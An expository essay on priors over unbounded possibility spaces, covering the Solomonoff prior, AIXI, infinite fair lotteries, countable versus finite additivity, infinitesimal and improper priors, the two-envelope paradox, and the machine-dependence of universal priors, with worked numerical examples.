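# Priors over unbounded possibility spaces and what they do to an agent's decisions

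## What does it mean to assign probabilities to every possible world?

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses before it has any evidence. In ordinary statistics, the hypotheses form a short list or a range of values for one unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have also studied priors over every world that a computer program could describe. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later combined a version of it with a decision rule to define AIXI, an idealized agent for acting in any computable environment.

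Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, traces the hope behind the project to Leibniz, who imagined scholars settling their disputes by calculation. On one reading, Leibniz wanted them to calculate which proposition the evidence made most probable. No one can run Solomonoff's prior or AIXI exactly, but they are useful because they define such a calculation precisely enough for us to see where it goes wrong.

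### Beliefs, evidence and bets

A rational agent's beliefs today depend on what it believed yesterday and what it has learned since. Yesterday's beliefs depend in the same way on those of the day before. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that this chain has to start somewhere, and it starts with the prior. A prior assigns a weight to each hypothesis in a mutually exclusive set, one of which is true, and the weights sum to one.

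Evidence then changes the weights by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $x$,

$$P(H\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(x\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

To update on an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's old weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so each starts at 1/2. Three heads in a row have a probability of 1/27 under the first hypothesis and 8/27 under the second, so after seeing them the agent changes the weights to 1/9 and 8/9. It then predicts the next flip by averaging the two hypotheses' predictions by weight, which gives a probability of 17/27, or about 63 percent, for heads. Statisticians call this weighted average a Bayes mixture, and Solomonoff's prior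 is a very large one.

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. An agent that could be in any possible world therefore has a strong reason to rule nothing out in advance.

To choose an action, an agent needs a decision rule as well as beliefs. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. If only money matters, a 50 percent chance of $100 is better than a certain $10, because its expected value is $50. Rathmanner and Hutter give a medical example. A test puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 percent. On some scale of harm, failing to treat a real cancer does 1 unit and treating a healthy patient does 0.01. The expected harm is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009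 from treating and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from waiting, so the doctor should treat, even though the patient probably doesn't have cancer. The same arithmetic lets an improbable hypothesis determine a decision whenever the stakes are high enough, and the rule sets no limit on how improbable the hypothesis can be.

An agent makes many such choices, and each one affects what it sees next. The usual model is a loop in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns an action (or probabilities for actions). An environment is a rule that takes the history plus the latest action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this model assumes little. Because both rules may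 depend on everything that has happened, the world need not be stationary, and it may contain other agents who are also learning.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff proposed listing every environment that a computer can simulate. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the programs for such a machine cover essentially every environment science deals with, because scientific models consist of precise rules, which can be written as algorithms. This claim is about our world as well as mathematics, and it could be false, but it is reasonable.

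Programs are finite strings of bits, so there are infinitely many of them, but their weights must have a finite total. Giving each program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ ensures this if the programs are prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. To see why, suppose each bit of the machine's input tape is set by flipping a fair coin. The chance that the tape begins with a particular program of $\ell$ bits is then $2^{-\ell}$. No tape can begin with two different programs, because one of them would be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities for all the programs sum to at most one. This result is called Kraft's inequality.

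The length of the shortest program that produces an object $x$ on a universal machine $U$ is the object's Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}$$

A string of one thousand nines has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A typical random string of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself, so it needs roughly 3,300 bits. The complexity of an environment $\nu$, written $K(\nu)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Switching to another universal machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed constant, which may be large.

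### The Solomonoff prior

The Solomonoff prior gives every computable hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and mixes their predictions. The probability that the agent's data begin with the string $x$ is then

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

(The sum also covers a slightly wider class that includes semimeasures, which are assignments that may leave some probability unallocated.) The definition follows Epicurus's old advice to keep every theory that fits the data, because it gives every computable theory a nonzero weight. It also favors simpler theories, as William of Ockham is remembered for doing, because each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight.

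There is another route to the same place. Feed the universal machine pure coin-flip noise and ask how likely its output is to start with $x$. The answer is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers the minimal programs whose output starts with $x$, meaning those from which one cannot cut bits off the end and still get $x$. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that $M$ and $\xi$ agree up to a constant factor, although $M$ mixes only deterministic programs. Chance comes back in through the mixing: an agent that is unsure which of many fixed sequences it is watching will give probabilities, just as if the source were random.

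Suppose that only two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far, one 10 bits long and the other 20. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter. If the two disagree about the next bit, the agent gives the shorter program's bit a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 percent. As long as both keep fitting, the odds stay the same, because both programs give the data probability one and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. If they disagree and the shorter program is wrong, its weight falls to zero and the longer one gets all the weight.

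Numbers can make up for length, however. If 1,024 different 20-bit programs all predicted the other bit, the two predictions would be equally likely.

The factor of 1,024 can be derived by counting bit strings. If all strings of exactly 100 bits are equally likely, a 10-bit program followed by 90 idle bits accounts for $2^{90}$ of them and a 20-bit program followed by 80 idle bits for $2^{80}$, so the ratio is again 1,024. A preference for simplicity therefore follows from treating all bit strings as equally likely, and Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Ockham's razor. That seems too strong, because the derivation assumes a fair coin and a particular machine, and somebody who doubted that short programs deserve more weight could doubt those choices as well.

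### What the prior guarantees

The case for the Solomonoff prior rests much more on what one can prove about its predictions. The basic fact is dominance. Since $\xi$ is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } \nu \text{ in the class}$$

For each computable hypothesis, the mixture gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives them, no matter how much data there is.

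Dominance implies a limit on the predictor's errors, which is easiest to derive when the true source is a deterministic 20-bit program. The mixture then gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, no matter how long the sequence gets. That probability is at most the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each correct bit in turn, so the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities sum to at most $20 \ln 2$, about 13.9. Since $1-p \le -\ln p$ for any probability $p$, the total probability the predictor puts on wrong bits, summed over the whole sequence, stays below 13.9. For a 10-bit source, it stays below 7.

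For sources that involve chance, the target is the true probability of each symbol, and the theorem concerns the gap between the predicted and the true probabilities. Writing $h_t$ for the squared distance between them at step $t$ (Hutter uses the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities) and $\mu$ for the true source,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}[h_t]\ \le\ K(\mu)\ln 2$$

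The total expected squared error over an infinite future is finite, and its upper bound grows in proportion to the complexity of the source. Hutter also shows that no rival prior with a short program gives a tighter bound, apart from a constant, and he uses a counting argument to show that errors on this scale are unavoidable for most sources.

The theorem is strong, but it limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. Suppose an agent repeatedly sees the same complicated image, which takes a million bits to describe. The limit on total error is then on the order of a million, which is useless to an agent that has already seen the image twice and can predict that it will appear again. Hutter has a sharper result for this case. It counts past observations towards the description of the source, and the expected future error drops to a small constant.

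After $n$ ones in a row, the probability of a zero is about $2^{-K(n)}$, which is larger when $n$ has a short description. An agent that had watched the sun rise every day would therefore worry more about day 1,048,576, which is $2^{20}$, than about a nearby day whose number takes longer to describe. Hutter concedes that this looks odd but partly defends it by noting that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

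All of these results assume realizability, meaning that the true source is among the hypotheses in the mixture. Game theorists call a closely related condition a "grain of truth", and Meulemans and colleagues restate the classic theorem behind it, that if the mixture gives the true source positive weight, its predictions converge to the true ones with probability one. Without realizability, the proof above fails at its first step because there is no fixed fraction to start from. A prior over all computable worlds makes the assumption about as mild as it can be while still allowing step-by-step approximation of the mixture, but it does not remove the assumption.

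### Why nobody can compute it

To find $K(x)$, one would run programs in order of length until one printed $x$. But some programs run for a very long time before printing anything, and no general method can tell these from programs that run forever without printing. A short program still running after a million years might yet print $x$ and be the shortest that does. So $K$ is not computable, and neither is the prior built on it.

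We can still approximate the prior from below. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel, a few more steps of each in every round, and add a program's weight to a running total whenever it prints a string that starts with $x$. The total never falls and converges to $M(x)$, but we can't compute how far it still has to rise. Predictions are harder to approximate, because each estimate of the next bit's probability is a ratio of two such totals, which can rise or fall as the totals grow. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) therefore classifies $M$ as lower semicomputable, meaning that it can be approximated from below, but its conditional probabilities as only limit computable, meaning that approximations eventually converge but may overshoot and undershoot on the way. As *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes, we can also cap the programs' length and running time to get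 a prior that a computer can evaluate, but this replaces $M$ with a different prior.

No cleverer definition avoids the problem, because every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence. A program can run the predictor, read its forecast for the next bit, and print whichever bit the forecast makes less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit much more than an even chance. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence therefore roughly halves with every bit and eventually falls below any fixed positive fraction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a logic of induction, and Sterkenburg starts from it in asking whether universal prediction is possible at all. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the general result that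 no semimeasure computable to any desired accuracy dominates all computable measures. Solomonoff's mixture can cover every computable world only because it is uncomputable, which means that no program can calculate its forecasts and so none can be written to contradict them.

### From predicting to acting

AIXI puts the pieces together. It uses a version of the Solomonoff prior in which programs receive the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, and it plans by expected utility with reward as the utility. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ cycles, it takes the action

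$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$, past and future. That total is the weight of one possible course of events, and the square bracket contains the reward still to come in it. The alternating sums and maxima to the left work through the rest of the agent's life as a chess program works through a game. They average over what the environment might do next, assume the agent responds with its best action, and repeat this until the last cycle. Learning needs no separate mechanism, because a program that contradicts the history drops out of the last sum.

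Suppose AIXI is weighing the same two toy programs and has one choice left, between two levers. In the 10-bit world, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives nothing. In the 20-bit world, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 1. The left lever scores 0.5/1,024 and the right lever scores 1/1,048,576, so AIXI pulls the left lever, which scores 512 times higher. AIXI would pull the right lever only if its reward in the 20-bit world exceeded 512. That cannot happen if rewards stay between 0 and 1, as Meulemans and colleagues assume. If rewards have no upper limit, a large enough reward in a longer program's world can always outweigh that program's lower weight.

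*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. This result nearly restates AIXI's definition, since AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes that average. It is also a good deal weaker than the error limit for prediction, which holds in each computable world separately. The guarantee is weaker because an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. If an agent's prior makes an action look dangerous enough, the agent will never take it and never find out whether it was dangerous. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends the finite-error result to environments that respond to actions, but the result covers only the history the agent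 lives through, so its predictions about the histories it avoided remain untested.

Hutter describes AIXI with a fixed finite lifetime as limit computable, and Meulemans and colleagues add that the version with an infinite horizon is not. AIXI therefore lies outside its own class of hypotheses. That class excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI, so realizability fails in those worlds.

Four difficulties arise when there are infinitely many possible worlds. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot have equal weights that sum to one, so any prior over them must favour some for reasons other than evidence. Some short programs describe whole universes, and these universes may contain agents with a motive to steer the predictions of anyone who relies on the Solomonoff prior. If utility is unbounded, the utilities of the worlds that longer programs describe can grow faster than the programs' weights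 shrink, so expected utility may be undefined. And if a single world contains infinite value, adding up the value in it does not show whether it is better than another.

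## Why can an agent not treat infinitely many possibilities as equally likely?

An agent that has no idea which of several worlds it is in might give them all the same probability. It can do this for six worlds or six billion, but not if there is one world for every whole number. The standard example is a lottery with a ticket for every positive whole number, each with the same chance of winning. Philosophers often call it the de Finetti lottery, after the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who thought a rational agent could believe in it.

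Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each whole number, exactly one ticket wins, and every ticket has the same probability $p$ of winning. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Since some ticket wins, the rule requires $p+p+p+\cdots$ to equal one. If $p$ is zero, the sum is zero. If $p$ is positive, then for any whole number $k$ larger than $1/p$, the first $k$ tickets alone have a total probability above one. An agent whose probabilities are countably additive therefore cannot treat all the tickets as equally likely.

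A prior that obeys the rule therefore has to favour some tickets heavily. Its probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3, \ldots$ sum to one, so the running total must pass 0.99 at some ticket $N$. The first $N$ tickets then have at least 99 percent of the probability, and the infinitely many tickets after them share the rest. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, $N$ is only 7. A flatter prior can make $N$ a billion or far larger, but $N$ is always finite. The Solomonoff prior also has 99 percent of its total weight on some finite set of hypotheses.

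De Finetti found it strange that a formal axiom should force anyone to be so opinionated. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha, 2004) reports a related complaint from the philosopher Kevin Kelly about a law of nature that has held so far but might one day fail. Countable additivity requires an agent to be nearly certain that the first failure, if there is one, will come before some particular date and not in the endless time after it.

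### Giving up countable additivity

De Finetti kept the equal probabilities by replacing countable additivity with finite additivity, which requires the probabilities of exclusive events to add up only when there are finitely many events. Each ticket, and so every finite set of tickets, can then have probability zero while the whole lottery has probability one. There is no contradiction, because the lottery's probability doesn't have to equal the sum of infinitely many zeros. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), the statistician L. J. Savage agreed with de Finetti that no argument compelled countable additivity.

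Giving every ticket the same probability still leaves many other probabilities open, including the probability that the winning number is even. *The supertask of an infinite lottery* (2015) constructs two finitely additive probabilities that both give every ticket zero, but one gives the even numbers 1/2 and the other gives them 1/3. We could instead use the limiting share of even numbers among the first $n$ tickets as $n$ grows, which is 1/2, but some sets have no limiting share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God’s Lottery* gives the example of numbers with an odd number of digits. They make up about 10 percent of the numbers up to 10,000 and about 90 percent of those up to 100,000, and their share keeps swinging between the two as $n$ grows.

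Limiting shares also depend on how the tickets are numbered, which should be irrelevant in a fair lottery. Suppose that relabelling the tickets never changes a probability. We can relabel the even numbers as the multiples of four, or as the even numbers that are not multiples of four, so all three sets have the same probability $x$. The last two sets together make up the first, so $x=2x$ and $x$ is zero. The same argument gives the odd numbers zero, yet the winning ticket must be even or odd. The agent therefore cannot assign any probability to "even". Pruss (2022) states the general result that only two finitely additive probabilities are unchanged by every relabelling. He has some sympathy for Peter van Inwagen's suggestion that finite sets have probability zero, sets that leave out finitely many tickets have probability one, and all other sets have no defined probability. An agent with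 those beliefs could not price a simple bet on an even number.

The agent runs into worse trouble when it learns from evidence. Suppose a host draws two different tickets from the lottery, shuffles them and lays them face down side by side. By symmetry, the probability that the right ticket is larger is 1/2. The agent turns over the left ticket and sees a 7. Only six tickets are smaller than 7, and any finite set of tickets has probability zero, so the agent is now certain that the right ticket is larger. It would have become certain of this whatever number it saw. If it had turned over the right ticket instead, it would have become certain that the left one was larger.

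In *Countably infinite fair lotteries and sorting*, Pruss (2015) credits this observation to Bartha and extends it to a hundred shuffled tickets. At each ticket, the agent is nearly certain that the next one will be larger, even though it knows that a hundred shuffled tickets almost never come out in ascending order.

Conglomerability is the property that fails here. Take a set of exclusive possibilities $E$, one of which is true, such as the possible values of the left ticket. A probability is conglomerable with respect to that set if, for every event $A$,

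$$\inf_E P(A\mid E)\ \le\ P(A)\ \le\ \sup_E P(A\mid E)$$

Conglomerability requires the agent's present probability for $A$ to lie within the range of the probabilities it might have after learning which $E$ is true. The example violates this, because the present probability is 1/2 and every later one is 1. The problem is not limited to lotteries. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, restate the known result that a probability is conglomerable for all countable sets of possibilities exactly when it is countably additive.

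A bookmaker can exploit the failure with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Before anyone turns over a ticket, the bookmaker offers a bet in which the agent wins $6 if the right ticket is smaller and loses $5 if it is larger. At even odds the bet is worth 50 cents, so the agent accepts. Once the left ticket is face up, the bookmaker offers a second bet, in which the agent wins $4 if the right ticket is larger and loses $7 if it is smaller. The agent is now certain that the right ticket is larger, so it accepts again. The two bets together lose the agent a dollar whether the right ticket is larger (it loses $5 and wins $4) or smaller (it wins $6 and loses $7).

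Turning down the opening bet does not help much. The agent can foresee that it will take the later bet, on which it now expects to lose $1.50 on average. It would therefore pay up to $1.50 to avoid seeing the left ticket, even though looking is free.

Pruss (2024) describes another oddity, which arises when the agent randomizes. An agent wins a game if it names a number at least as large as one drawn from the fair lottery. Any number it names will almost certainly lose, because only finitely many tickets are that small. But if it lets a second fair lottery choose the number, by symmetry it has at least a one-half chance of winning. Once it saw the chosen number, though, it would expect to lose and want to draw again.

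### Do sure losses prove anything?

An agent who follows de Finetti in giving every ticket probability zero can also be led into a sure loss. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine one bet for every ticket. On bet $n$, the agent pays $2 if ticket $n$ wins and receives $1/2^n$ dollars if it does not. The agent expects to gain from each bet, but whichever ticket wins, the bets together bring in less than $1 and cost $2.

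Arntzenius and colleagues deny that an agent ruined by infinitely many good bets must be irrational, and their reason has nothing to do with probability. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes, but she is expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1. The same is true of every other piece, so if she follows the argument she takes them all and is expelled. Eve's problem is that she cannot bind herself to stop, and Arntzenius and colleagues think the agent who accepts the bets may have the same problem.

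This is a good reply to the ticket-by-ticket bets. It is less convincing for the two face-down tickets, where the bookmaker needs an offer ready for each possible left ticket but the agent makes only two bets.

Defenders of finite additivity also object that Dutch book arguments prove too much. If an agent must accept every bet at an exactly fair price, the same argument rules out ordinary continuous distributions, such as the one for a dart equally likely to land anywhere along a line. In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran answers by requiring the bookmaker to add a small bonus to each bet, so that the agent accepts only bets it strictly prefers. Over a countable list of bets, the bookmaker can shrink the bonuses fast enough to keep their total small. Uncountably many positive bonuses always sum to infinity, which the bookmaker cannot pay, so the amended argument supports countable additivity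 but nothing stronger.

Easwaran has a second argument that involves no betting. Compare the fair lottery with one in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is the winning ticket. Ticket $n$ then wins with probability $1/2^n$, which is more than the zero it gets in the fair lottery. Every ticket holder would be better off in the coin lottery, although both lotteries have exactly one winner. If the tickets are scientific hypotheses, changing from the fair prior to the coin prior would make every hypothesis more probable at once. Easwaran concludes that the fair lottery's zeros are not probabilities. Stewart and Nielsen prove that the principle behind this argument is at least as demanding as conglomerability, so the argument should not persuade anyone who already accepts failures of conglomerability. They are right about the logic, but I suspect many people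 would find the coin lottery harder to dismiss than the inequality.

### A positive chance for every world

A ticket with probability zero might still win, but Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Many philosophers therefore want priors to be regular, meaning that every possible world gets a positive probability. A prior can do this for countably many worlds, as the coin lottery shows, but no assignment of real numbers can do it for uncountably many, such as all infinite sequences of coin tosses.

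If there are uncountably many possible worlds, a prior must give zero probability to all but countably many of them. For any positive integer $n$, fewer than $n$ worlds can have a probability above $1/n$, because $n$ such worlds would have a total probability above 1. Every positive probability is above $1/n$ for some $n$, so we can count all the worlds with positive probability by listing those above $1/2$, then those above $1/3$, and so on. Solomonoff avoided the problem by considering only worlds that programs describe, and there are only countably many programs.

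Some philosophers and mathematicians would rather use a number system that contains infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each ticket in the fair lottery can then have the same infinitesimal probability. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) argues that real numbers are too coarse for this lottery, because we expect to get the probability of any set of tickets by adding up the probabilities of its tickets. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) develop a theory with a new kind of infinite sum that allows this addition and gives every possible outcome a positive probability. Adding a ticket to a set also always makes the set more probable, as one would expect.

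Timothy Williamson argued against infinitesimal probabilities using a fair coin tossed forever. Let $x$ be the probability that every toss lands heads. The probability that every toss after the first lands heads should also be $x$, since those tosses also form an endless run. But for every toss to land heads, the first must land heads too, which halves the probability. So $x=x/2$, and $x$ must be zero even if infinitesimals are allowed. A defender of infinitesimals has to say that two endless runs of fair tosses can have different probabilities of landing all heads because one includes an extra toss. That is consistent, but it gives up some of the symmetry that made the fair lottery attractive.

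Infinitesimals do not solve the lottery's other problems. They are all smaller than $1/2^n$ for every finite $n$, so every ticket is still more likely to win in the coin lottery, as *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries* (Pruss 2014) points out. The agent that sees a 7 is now certain to within an infinitesimal, and it accepts the same losing bets. Easwaran argues in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that the search for infinitesimal probabilities rests on a mistake, because two events can both have probability zero and still differ elsewhere in the agent's probability function, for instance because only one of them is possible. The dispute hardly matters for decisions about finite stakes, since an infinitesimal chance of a finite prize is worth less than any fraction of a cent and can only break ties.

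### Weights without a total

Bartha suggests that the agent can call two tickets equally likely without giving either a probability. It would swap a bet on ticket 5 for the same bet on ticket 9, but it has no price for either bet alone, because it has only the ratios between the tickets' likelihoods. Statisticians have long worked this way with improper priors, which are weights whose total is infinite and so can't be normalized.

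Often this works very well. Suppose a thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 degrees, and an agent gives every possible true temperature $\theta$ the same weight. After a reading $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\ \propto\ 1\times e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The right-hand side has a finite total, so the agent can rescale it to sum to one, which gives a normal distribution centred on the reading. If the reading is 20.3, the agent is about 95 percent sure that the temperature is between 19.3 and 21.3. A very wide proper prior gives nearly the same answer, which is a good reason to trust the result.

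How much data the agent needs to reach a proper distribution depends on the problem. In Pruss (2026), *A double lottery and non-normalized probabilities*, the fair lottery picks a number $N$, and then a number is drawn at random from 1 to $N$. After one draw, $k$, every $n$ from $k$ up has weight $1/n$, and these weights still have an infinite sum. After a second draw from the same range, the weights are $1/n^2$, and their sum is finite. If the larger draw is 10, the probability that $N$ is exactly 10 is about 9.5 percent, and the probability that it is 100 or more is about the same. The agent now has a proper distribution for $N$, although the expected value of $N$ is still infinite.

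Problems arise when an agent compares hypotheses that have separate weights. Suppose one hypothesis is that a quantity is exactly zero and the other is that it could be anything, with a flat weight of $c$ per unit. A measurement with a standard deviation of 1 comes out at 3. The odds in favour of "anything" are then $c/0.0044$. With $c=1$ they are about 226 to 1 in favour, and with $c=0.001$ they are more than 4 to 1 against. In the thermometer example $c$ would have cancelled, but here the answer depends on it and nothing in the problem fixes its value. Pruss finds the same problem when a fair coin decides between the fair lottery and the coin-toss lottery. No choice of weights makes heads and tails equal, because one side's total weight is infinite or zero and the other's is positive and finite.

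We cannot settle such questions by cutting the range off at some large number and then moving the cut-off outwards, because the answer depends on how we cut off each end. If we cut a flat prior off at $-L$ and $L$, the probability of a positive value is 1/2, but if we cut it off at $-L$ and $2L$, it is 2/3, however large $L$ becomes. A reader's comment on Pruss's post shows that data may not help. The fair lottery picks $N$, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads the agent sees $N$, and on tails it sees half of $N$, rounded up. Suppose it sees 50. Then either the coin landed heads and $N$ is 50, or it landed tails and $N$ is 99 or 100. These three cases have equal weight, so the probability of tails is 2/3. It would be 2/3 whatever number the agent saw, even though the coin is fair.

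Suppose there is a cut-off, so that $N$ goes up to an even number $M$. Three times out of four, the agent sees a number no larger than $M/2$ and gives tails a probability of 2/3. Otherwise it sees a larger number and knows that the coin landed heads. Its average probability for tails is therefore 1/2, as it should be. If the cut-off moves outwards while the observed number stays fixed, $M/2$ eventually exceeds that number, but the agent would still see a number larger than $M/2$ one time in four.

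Marginalization paradoxes are harder to spot. In an example from the statisticians Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid, two exponentially distributed lifetimes, $X$ and $Y$, have failure rates $\theta\phi$ and $\phi$, and the agent wants to know the ratio $\theta$. It has a proper prior $\pi(\theta)$ and a flat one for $\phi$. Working from both lifetimes, it gets an answer that depends only on their ratio $z=Y/X$:

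$$\pi(\theta\mid x,z)\ \propto\ \frac{\theta\,\pi(\theta)}{(\theta+z)^3}$$

So the agent should reach the same conclusion if it learns only $z$. But the distribution of $z$ depends on $\theta$ alone, and Bayes' rule applied to $z$ gives the same expression with a power of 2 in place of 3. Suppose $\theta$ is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and $z$ is 1. The probability that $\theta$ is 1 is then 8/11, or 73 percent, with the power of 3 and 4/7, or 57 percent, with the power of 2.

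*The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) stresses that such conflicts arise in ordinary statistical problems, not just contrived ones. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) traces the error to the assumption that an answer that depends only on $z$ must be the answer given $z$. For improper priors, that inference needs a further condition, which fails here because every range of values for $z$ has infinite weight. If the agent instead gives $\phi$ a weight of $1/\phi$, which treats every doubling of the rate alike, the two routes agree. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) concludes that one cannot handle improper priors as if they obeyed all the rules for proper ones, so an agent that calculates automatically would need to check each time that the rules it uses still hold.

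### The two envelopes

The two-envelope problem shows how these difficulties affect a decision. A host puts some money in one envelope and twice as much in another, shuffles them and hands one to the agent, who can keep it or swap. Suppose the agent's envelope contains $8. The other contains $16 or $4, and if these are equally likely, it is worth $10 on average, 25 percent more than the agent has. The same reasoning applies to any other amount, so the agent should apparently swap without looking, and then want to swap back.

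If the amounts are powers of two, $16 and $4 are equally likely for an agent holding $8 only if the smaller sum is as likely to be $8 as $4. For the argument to work at every amount, every power of two must be equally likely to be the smaller sum, which is the infinite fair lottery again. If the list of amounts is finite, the overall advantage of swapping disappears. For example, suppose the pair is equally likely to be $1 and $2, $2 and $4, or $4 and $8. Over the six equally likely ways to receive an envelope, swapping gains a total of $1 for agents holding $1, $1 for those holding $2, and $2 for those holding $4. Agents holding $8 lose $4, which cancels these gains.

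Storkey shows that an agent who is indifferent at every amount also needs a prior that cannot be normalized if the amounts run from zero to infinity, because each possible value of the smaller sum must have twice the weight of the value double its size.

It would be natural to conclude that a proper prior solves the problem. Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, showed that it does not. Let the smaller sum be $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^n/3^{n+1}$, for $n=0,1,2$ and so on. These probabilities sum to one. An agent that finds $1 should obviously swap. If it finds a larger amount $2^n$, it has either the smaller sum of one pair or the larger sum of the pair before, and the odds are

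$$\frac{2^n}{3^{n+1}}:\frac{2^{n-1}}{3^n}=2:3$$

The other envelope therefore holds double with probability 2/5 and half with probability 3/5. Its expected value is $\tfrac25\times 2+\tfrac35\times\tfrac12=1.1$ times the amount the agent has. Swapping looks at least 10 percent better whatever amount the agent finds.

This time the probabilities are valid, but the expected value of the smaller sum is $\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac43+\tfrac{16}{9}+\cdots\right)$, which is infinite. Broome connects the puzzle to the St Petersburg gamble, a game with an infinite expected payout. Any amount the agent could find is finite, so it is always less than the expected value of an envelope before it is opened. If the list of amounts is cut off, the gains and losses from switching balance as before, because agents with the largest amount lose what the others gain. But that loss grows by a third each time the cut-off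 doubles, so it does not vanish in the limit.

Arntzenius and colleagues show how an agent with a similar prior can be led to lose money. The agent owns lottery ticket A, whose value has not yet been drawn. For one cent, officials offer to exchange it for ticket B, which is worth about 14 percent more on average whatever A turns out to be worth, and even more if A is worth only $1. The agent pays, and the officials then offer, for another cent, to exchange B for a ticket that is better than B in the same way. The agent pays again and receives ticket A. It now has its original ticket and is two cents poorer, although each trade looked good at every possible value of the ticket it gave up. The standard way to prevent this is to put an upper limit on utility, which Arntzenius and colleagues would accept only as a last resort.

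## How do the choice of programming language and the exclusion of uncomputable worlds affect an agent?

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of a universal machine, which amounts to choosing a programming language. The prior also leaves out every world that no program can simulate. Neither does much harm to a predictor with enough data, but both are a bigger problem for an agent that has to act, because it learns only about the actions it takes.

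### What a change of language costs

Take two universal machines, $U$ and $V$. Since $U$ can run any program, there is a compiler, a fixed program that makes $U$ behave like $V$. Putting this compiler in front of any program for $V$ gives a program for $U$ with the same output. If the compiler is $c$ bits long, then for every object $x$

$$K_U(x)\ \le\ K_V(x)+c$$

A compiler in the other direction gives the same inequality with $U$ and $V$ exchanged. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer compiler, however complicated $x$ is, a result known as the invariance theorem.

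Suppose a deterministic source takes 10,000 bits to describe on $V$, and the compiler is 300 bits long. The limit on a predictor's total error is the description length times $\ln 2$, so moving from $V$ to $U$ raises it from about 6,931 to at most 7,139. Both limits are finite, so the errors eventually become negligible on either machine.

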